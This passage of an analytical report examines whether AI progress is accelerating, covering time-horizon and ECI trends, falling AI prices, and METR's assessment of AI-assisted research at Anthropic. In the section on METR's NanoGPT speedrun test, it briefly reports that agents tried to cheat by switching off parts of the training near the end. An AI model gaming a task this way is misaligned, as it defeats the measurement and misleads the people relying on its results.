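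Records of real work inside AI companies come closer to showing a trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates the length of research task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. This 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with OpenAI's figure adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

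The measured growth depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. Between March and the autumn, OpenAI's agents raised their success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Drawing S-shaped curves of the type METR uses through these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the autumn, or a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in the autumn, because agents improved quickly on long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones.

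This calculation uses only two success rates for each date and extrapolates well beyond them to reach 80%. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to AI as the models improved. Even so, the figures suggest fast progress on real research tasks at the 50% success level, from a much lower starting point than the benchmarks imply. They cannot show a break in 2024 because they begin in 2026.

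### The choice of unit

Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take up to an hour, and this limit doubles every year. A test contains 10 tasks that take up to an hour, 10 that take one to two hours, and 10 that take two to four hours. Beyond four hours, it has 20 tasks for every doubling in length.

| Year | Longest task | Doublings since the start | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 10 |
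| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3 | 50 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 | 70 |

The same system's progress follows a different pattern on each of three measures. It is constant when measured in doublings. It has a slope break in year 2 when measured in tasks solved, after which the yearly gain is 20 instead of 10. It accelerates throughout when measured in hours, because each year's gain is twice the last.

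The same conversion connects the ECI with time horizons. According to Naam, about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A gain of 8.3 points a year means a doubling every 7 months, and 15.5 points a year means one every 4 months. The two measures also cover many of the same models and similar kinds of work, so their agreement on a break in 2024 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

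A smooth change of unit can turn a straight line into a curve, but it cannot remove a sudden change of slope. To remove the 2024 break, the new unit would itself have to bend at the level of ability where the break occurs, near 127 on the ECI. That would be a strange coincidence unless the tests changed at about the same time as the models. This is possible, because developers write harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. The ECI does more than count solved tasks. Its formula estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, but it assumes that success rises with ability along the same basic curve on every benchmark. If newer benchmarks depart from that curve, the index can bend even when progress is steady. METR's test likewise combines a set of short tasks with separate collections of longer ones.

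Comparing when models reach the same score avoids the problem. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 became the first non-reasoning model to beat the score o1-mini had set in September 2024, a lag of five and a half months. Any scale that ranks the models in the same order gives the same lag. A longer lag at the score o1 reached in December 2024 would have been good evidence that reasoning models improved faster than non-reasoning models. However, that lag can't be measured because Epoch's non-reasoning series ends with GPT-4.5, which scored below o1.

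An AI system's time horizon could also shoot upwards while the system improved at an ordinary pace, because a system that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect horizons to accelerate because the planning skills needed for a task of several weeks should also help with one of several months. A commenter on the post objects that being able to handle tasks of several weeks does not make junior programmers ready to lead projects that last years.

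### A lasting trend or a passing gain

A new training method can speed up progress for a few years without changing its long-run rate. Suppose a laboratory's total training compute triples every year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 10% in one year and to 50% in the next, then stays there. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 30-fold in the first year, 15-fold in the second and threefold each year after that. If each tenfold increase in this compute adds 10 points to a capability score, the yearly gains are about 15 points, 12 points and then 5. The models keep their earlier gains, but progress slows sharply once there is little compute left to shift from other kinds of training.

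*METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. The readings up to November 2026 do not show a slowdown, but the prediction covers another year. Laboratories might also find another method that they can scale up just as quickly. A series of temporary gains would look like a slope break, and for practical purposes would be one, as long as new gains kept arriving.

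Claude Mythos Preview raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Todd cites outside estimates that put it on Epoch's existing trend, but on Anthropic's own version of the index, it made about six months of progress in two months. Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that one could argue for a single step at Mythos based on public models alone, but unreleased models point to a steeper slope. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

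### Evidence that would settle it

One new record score will not settle whether AI capability has left its earlier trend, but more time would help. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176. Starting from the trend value of 162 in June 2026, growth at the old pace of 8.3 points a year would give about 167, OpenAI's pace of 16.4 would give 171, and a faster pace of 20 would give 173. All three lie inside the interval. By mid-2028, the old pace and the current one would be 12 points apart, which is larger than the scatter of individual models around the trend line.

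To find out whether the break extends beyond mathematics and programming, researchers would need to test models from before and after 2024 on other kinds of work. They could give GPT-4 and its successors new tasks in law, design or scientific planning, and have human experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The tasks would need to range from easy to hard, because if every early model scored zero, the results would not show how fast those models were improving. All models would need the same tasks and judges, so that a change in the test could not produce a break. If progress on these tasks also sped up in 2024, the acceleration would be hard to attribute to mathematics and programming benchmarks alone.

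The most useful figures for testing the passing-gain explanation are those that show how laboratories divide their training compute. If progress slowed again once reinforcement learning's share levelled off, the break would have been a temporary burst. If the ECI were still rising by 14 points a year two years after that, without a similar shift to another method, the explanation would be very hard to defend.

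## Has AI become cheaper faster than before?

AI prices have fallen steeply, but there is no good evidence that the decline sped up at a particular date, the way capability growth did in 2024. Estimates of the decline vary from 7% to more than tenfold a year, mostly because researchers measure the prices of different things.

### Four prices

Companies charge for AI by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. The price per token is easy to look up but means little on its own, because models differ in the quality of their output and in how many tokens they need. The price of a fixed benchmark score is the lowest cost of reaching that score, such as 60% on an exam. The cost per completed task includes all the spending needed to finish the task, including failed attempts. The frontier cost is the cost of running the best model available.

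These can move in opposite directions within a single year, as in this invented example:

| | Last year's best model | This year's cheap model | This year's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per question | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per question | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.17 | $0.017 | $0.63 |

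Achieving a 60% score now costs a tenth of what it did, while the total cost of using the best model has risen fivefold. The best model's price per token has not changed. If last year's model still sells for $10, a price index that tracks each product separately also shows no change.

### Prices per token

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, or yearly falls of 47% and 36%. A 600-fold fall in six years requires prices to halve about every eight months, so the total probably also reflects the arrival of cheaper kinds of model.

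*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents the most careful price index so far, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only 7% a year. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and an index that follows individual models misses that improvement.

Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and calculated how the price of a given level of capability changed. This quality-adjusted price index, which economists call a hedonic index, fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose by 7% a year over the same months, so the entire decline came from better models.

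The result is sensitive to the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out these six barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one treatment of measurement error it reduced the estimated yearly price decline from 59% to 32%. The estimate can change even when the ranking doesn't because a price index depends on how far apart the models are on the capability scale.

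### The price of a fixed score

Measured price declines are much larger when researchers track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. In a 2025 study of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

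A lower token price exaggerates the saving if the newer model needs more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) corrected for this by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They regressed the logarithm of this cost on the model's score and the date, so the date's coefficient gives the yearly price change at a fixed score. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

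| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, record-setting models | 90% interval | Yearly price fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The programming estimate is based on 13 observations and is compatible with no decline in price. Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range.

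Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with a study by Emberson and Roodman, which looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks at different dates (summarised in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The price fell 13-fold a year on average, about six times as fast as the price of computing power once did. This compares AI with another technology, but identifying a break would require comparing the decline with AI's own earlier price trend.

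The study's best-known example is far from typical. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026. This is a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year, which is over six times the study's average.

Zhu's 40% annual decline is only a 1.7-fold fall, but it may be compatible with the 13-fold fall because the hedonic index averages over expensive and cheap models alike and ignores savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu also found that the lowest token price among models better than the median model of January 2025 fell by 37% a year. That median is a fairly low standard, and the decline is close to the 1.7-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for low scores. The two approaches disagree mostly about recently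 reached capabilities, where Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

### The bill for the best model

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Newer record-holders were larger or reasoned for longer.

Some of the progress in capability came from higher spending per answer. When Gundlach and colleagues hold cost constant, the yearly improvement among record-setting models shrinks by about half on GPQA Diamond and by less than a fifth in mathematics and programming. This extra spending could partly explain the 2024 break in capability, but the data begin too late to show how much.

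Higher bills matter less if models are also doing more work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the best models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this ratio has not risen as models improved. If horizons double about every 110 days, tasks at the horizon get about ten times longer each year. At a constant 3% of human cost, the bill for such a task also rises about tenfold a year, within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

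This explanation works for longer tasks, but the questions on GPQA Diamond stay the same from year to year, so a higher bill there means paying more for a better answer to the same question. In a reply to Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by helping models use longer outputs. Harder tasks often need more steps, so better training may not make them cheap.

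There is no proper index of the cost per completed task yet. Zhu withdrew an earlier estimate in November 2026. The revised paper has three versions of the cost series, with different starting dates and estimation windows. Their central estimates are rises of 36% and 120% a year and a fall of 38% a year, but every interval includes zero. The main problem is that Zhu only had token counts from July or August 2026 and had to apply them to all earlier months.

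### When an agent costs more than a person

METR's expenditure horizon, proposed in 2026, compares the cost of progress rather than the cost of a finished task. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers human time, running the AI and computing power for experiments, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

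METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate how much work each improvement took. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

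The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%. The agents also tried to cheat several times, such as by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

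These results are compatible with Redwood's 3%. An agent can do some tasks very cheaply and still run out of useful ideas when given a larger budget. For research, running out of ideas matters more than cost, since a laboratory wants to keep improving its methods after the easy gains are gone.

The human figure is very uncertain, and the comparison may be unfair to the agents because they began with a program that people had already heavily optimised. If people now also needed more than 16 hours per 1%, the true horizons would be higher. METR had not tested Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also measured agents working alone, whereas researchers normally use AI as a tool.

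### Hardware, algorithms and competition

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score can fall because chips do more computation per dollar, because software needs less computation, or because sellers accept lower profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They divide out the effect of cheaper hardware from the price decline for open-weight models and attribute the rest to algorithms. If prices fell faster for all models than for open-weight models, they use the difference to estimate the effect of competition.

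| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| More competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total, multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The competition estimate is weak because the error margins for open-weight models and for all models overlap, almost completely on GPQA Diamond and partly on AIME. The algorithm estimate depends on counting only record-setting models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a cost-conscious buyer picks the cheapest model, and that developers of other models may be aiming at speed or different abilities.

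The hardware factor is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at about 1.3-fold, which would raise the algorithm factor on GPQA Diamond to 3.5. The algorithm factor could also be lower. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips, so computation per dollar may understate hardware's contribution.

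Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ even more. Most measure how much less computation a developer needs to train a model to a given capability. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is about 2.5-fold a year, close to the threefold used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The NanoGPT speedrun implies five- or sixfold a year. If competition played no part, the 31-fold fall in price for the highest GPQA Diamond scores would imply a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22-fold after allowing for hardware.

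Much of this spread comes from the choice of target. The first model to reach a score is usually inefficient, so later developers can find large savings quickly, but the savings shrink once a target is several years old. In a contest like the speedrun, many people work on one small program, and their tricks may not work on large models. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers (distillation), which makes existing capabilities much cheaper but does little to reduce the cost of reaching new ones. Estimates based on recently reached scores are therefore a poor guide to how quickly algorithms advance the frontier.

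### A steep trend without a clear break

Researchers would need several years of comparable data before and after a break in AI price trends to identify when it happened, and the available series are too short. Gundlach and colleagues' data begin in April 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law*, the Epoch study tracks costs only from 2023 and extrapolates earlier values. Those extrapolated values cannot show whether the trend changed before 2023.

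Epoch's results also suggest that AI prices are falling more slowly than before. Prices fell by an average of 66% a quarter at first but 32% a quarter after two years, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*. Compounded over a year, the first rate is a 75-fold drop and the second is just under fivefold.

This pattern can make a steady process look like it is accelerating. Suppose the price of any score falls 75-fold in the first year after a model reaches it and more slowly later. A researcher whose sample shifts from scores reached long ago to scores reached recently will find faster declines, even though prices follow the same path for every score. This could explain why Epoch found in 2025 that prices fell fastest in the most recent data.

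Prices also fall in jumps. In Zhu's index, February and September 2025 account for half the total decline, because sellers introduced cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. Starting the index one month later lowers the estimated yearly fall from 40% to 35%. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. A test for structural breaks would have trouble telling a new trend from a popular product launch.

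The price data show a steep, irregular decline, but they are not enough to tell whether it sped up in 2024. They therefore do not establish a second break to match the one in capability.

### The price of research

The relevant price for a growth model is the cost of a given amount of research progress, using the cheapest workable combination of people, AI and experiments. None of the long series measures this. Token prices don't account for how many tokens the work takes. The price of last year's capability is relevant only to research that last year's models could do. The bill for the best model reflects better work as well as higher prices.

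AI laboratories also do not pay list prices for their own models. More competition lowers what customers pay, but it does not reduce the computation that a laboratory's research agents need. Estimates for research inside these companies should therefore exclude the competition factor. Without it, the figures of Gundlach and colleagues imply that costs fall about 4.6-fold a year in both science and mathematics, instead of 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold.

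Even this applies only to the AI part of the research budget. Suppose running AI models makes up 10% of research spending, and its price falls 13-fold in a year while wages and the cost of experiments stay the same. If spending shares stay constant, research as a whole becomes 23% cheaper. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it becomes only 12% cheaper, and a second 13-fold fall lowers the cost by only another 2%, unless machines take over more of the work.

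Larger budgets can raise research input as much as lower prices do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If its spending on AI research agents grew fourfold in a year while their cost fell 4.6-fold, the quantity of agent work would rise about 18-fold. The larger budget would account for nearly half of that growth in logarithmic terms. Spending cannot grow fourfold a year for long, so that part of the increase would eventually end even if prices kept falling.

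METR's expenditure horizon is the existing measure closest to what a growth model needs, because it puts a price on progress and includes experiments. But it covers only one small project and a few models, and no growth rate can be calculated from a rise from zero to $3,300. METR could repeat the test from the same starting point with each new generation of models, and with researchers and AI working together. Zhu recommends monthly token counts for a fixed set of tasks, which would show whether finished work is getting cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models. Economists could then calculate the price of research as a whole and check whether it has begun to fall faster.

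## Does AI-assisted research feed back strongly enough?

Cheaper AI lets a laboratory buy more research, but progress keeps accelerating only if that research improves the next AI systems enough, and those systems in turn add enough to research. In the most detailed published estimate, this feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress, so the estimate is compatible with what METR concluded in November 2026. After eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

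### Two loops and a threshold

Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea production function to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power ("compute") needed to train a model to a given capability. Current efficiency then affects later improvements through two loops.

In the self-feedback loop, ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. Studies of software, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), find that this loop cannot sustain acceleration on its own.

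The core loop passes through the AI systems. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds more improvements to the algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. With capability measured in ECI points, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, a total elasticity above one, becomes

r × u × k > 1

- r is the return to research, λ/β in the earlier notation.
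- u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one ECI point.
- k is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

The rule describes a laboratory whose staff and chips have stopped growing. It asks whether better AI alone would keep speeding progress up.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

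On a balanced growth path, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, which makes r equal to 1, because staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They set k to 6.5, the slope of a regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute. The threshold for u is therefore 1/6.5, or 15% per point. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and those points would have to double research effort to meet the threshold.

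The estimate of u is much cruder. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by 48%, which would eventually raise efficiency by another 48%. Each later round would be smaller, and the total efficiency gain would level off at almost fivefold.

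Each of these inputs could be wrong by enough to matter, as the table shows.

| Change to the calibration | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, not threefold | 18% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| k is 5.4, not 6.5 | 19% | 9% |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
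| Staff gained fourfold, but labour is a third of research costs | 15% | 3% |

Only the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress reverses the conclusion. That estimate, which dates from 2026 and covers all stages of training, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so adding tenfold algorithmic progress at a k of 6.5 would raise the ECI by about 25 points a year, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's trend. Threefold progress would raise it by 17, and lowering k to 5.4 as well would match the trend.

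Correcting the errors in u would mostly weaken the estimated loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. They also note that a gain in people's productivity raises research effort by a smaller factor, because labour is only one input. The calculation also combines the fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview with the 16 points for a different model, Opus 4.8.

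The 9% could instead understate the current return, because it is an average over 16 points and the threshold applies to the latest point. If the first eight points made staff only 17% more productive and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would be 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

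They also describe a way to estimate u without surveys, which treats a gain in capability as equivalent to having more agents. Estimates from 2023 imply that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more agents. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, u equals that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. At 30%, this share would have to be just over half for u to reach the threshold, and at 15%, u would fall slightly short even if the share were 100%. No laboratory has published the share, and the 2023 estimates are old and combine two studies of different tasks.

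Two of the paper's economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, say the calibration is very loose and meant as a first draft. They think none of the evidence for bottlenecks is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, gives outsiders their first independent view of research inside a leading laboratory. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, they held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid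 slowdown calls*.

The 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-fold in Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes newer models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. Outsiders can't rerun the tests on these models, but Epoch AI's record of public models has risen at a steady pace since September 2024.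 So either Anthropic has been catching up with its rivals, or most of the newest acceleration is in models that laboratories have not yet released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, though compute may still have contributed as much as it did before. According to Infobae, METR attributes roughly 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplies it by about 1.7.

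METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's explanation of the capability jump at Mythos Preview is consistent with this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that it interviewed the people involved and confirmed that they had made the underlying advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. That jump is part of the acceleration, but it is not evidence of a feedback loop.

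Readers can do little to check the 80% figure. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. METR published its overall conclusions freely but acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to fit the evidence together.

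According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the estimated speed-up could be too high because the index concentrates on work that is easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and Anthropic is still automating more of its research.

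Thezvi extrapolates from the report that AI may be less than a year away from fully automating its own improvement. That goes well beyond the published evidence. The extrapolation depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next, which can't be determined from a doubled pace of progress at one point in time.

### How a weak loop can double the pace

Staff and chips are still growing. In the calibration, research effort from people and experiments triples every year and training compute grows four- to fivefold. Under these conditions, a loop of strength F eventually multiplies the pace of capability growth by 1/(1 − F). At the calibrated strength of 0.56, the pace ends up 2.3 times what it would be without feedback. A strength of only 0.4 is enough to multiply the pace by 1.7, the AI-driven part of METR's estimate. If staff and chips then stopped growing, progress would slow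 again.

A stronger feedback loop can produce the same first year as a weaker one. The two cases below both start with algorithmic efficiency tripling and training compute growing 4.5-fold each year. AI then begins to assist research, raising research effort by 9% per ECI point in the first case and 17% in the second. The ratio λ/β is 1 in both, so we could not distinguish them using data from the steady years before AI assistance began.

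| Time since AI began to assist | Pace with 9% per point, λ = β = 1 | Pace with 17% per point, λ = β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 3 years | 2.3 | 24 |

After one year, progress is 1.8 times as fast in both cases. The weaker loop then levels off, while the equation for the stronger one reaches infinity after about 3.4 years. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up covers only one year, and its interval includes every value in the table from 1.8 to 2.3, so it doesn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. A second year of data from Anthropic would be far more informative.

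Even if the second case is right, the 3.4-year date deserves little confidence, because Ord's alternative equation would give no such date. The elasticities may also change, so a loop above the threshold today may later fall below it, as Cunningham and colleagues stress.

They call one version of this a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating that stage's compute would halve the total and double efficiency, after which AI could contribute nothing more. The doubling would add about 4.5 ECI points, a third of a year's progress at Epoch's current trend. Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Several such spurts in one year would look much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

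Progress could also accelerate only in the abilities that help with algorithmic research, while AI improves at its ordinary pace in other kinds of work. The feedback loop needs only those abilities, and many of them involve work that a computer can check. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it is also consistent with this narrower acceleration.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and other training that did not directly go into a released model, and 10% for final training runs. The case for a fast software feedback loop assumes that research can accelerate without waiting for new hardware. But if ideas are plentiful and chips are scarce, adding automated researchers mainly increases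 the number of experiments waiting to run.

How much they lengthen it depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. If each accounts for half of research costs and the elasticity is 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's value for the wider economy, unlimited machine labour would raise research effort by only 35% with compute held fixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI laboratories from changes in the price of researchers relative to compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

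The strength of the feedback depends partly on how large an experiment must be to be useful, which nobody knows. If small tests predict what will work in large models, a growing stock of chips allows more experiments every year. But if tests must grow in proportion to the models, the number of experiments could fall. With training runs growing 4.5-fold a year and a laboratory's chips growing 3.3-fold, it would fall by about a quarter every year.

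Even a good algorithm may need more compute before it improves a model. A 2025 study led by Hans Gundlach found that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until the laboratory buys more compute. A self-sustaining acceleration would then be impossible.

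However, the historical pattern may reflect what researchers were trying to achieve, in which case it would not limit AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips. Laboratories have looked for methods that work at large scale because their training runs kept growing. If compute became scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university groups already do.

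METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute, experiments or data that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as more information arrived. The finding is also weak evidence about a software-only loop, because the threshold for such a loop assumes a fixed stock of compute, and Anthropic's stock will presumably keep growing during those 12 months.

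### The same work for less, or new work

AI can raise research output by taking over work that researchers already do or by doing work that the laboratory could not do before. The first kind of gain is limited by the share of work that AI takes over. If AI takes over half of what researchers do and they move to the other half, research output can at most double. A fourfold gain requires AI to take over three quarters of the work, and a twelvefold gain about 92%. Further gains depend on the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti make the same argument about the whole economy.

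At Anthropic, the remaining tasks mostly required judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals in both engineering and research. In METR's interviews, staff similarly attributed the speed-up mainly to AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work.

This boundary seems to be moving. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and that Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos 5, which came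 between them, scored only 50.3%, so progress has not been steady. These are Anthropic's own tests, and making a better decision about the next step still falls short of finding a new research direction.

Cunningham and colleagues consider another possible loop, in which AI makes it cheaper to run AI, so that a fixed stock of chips supports more agents. Together with the core loop, this could push total feedback above the threshold even if neither loop would reach it alone. They assess this loop using METR's expenditure-horizon test, in which agents stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. If extra agents soon run out of useful ideas, making them cheaper adds very little.

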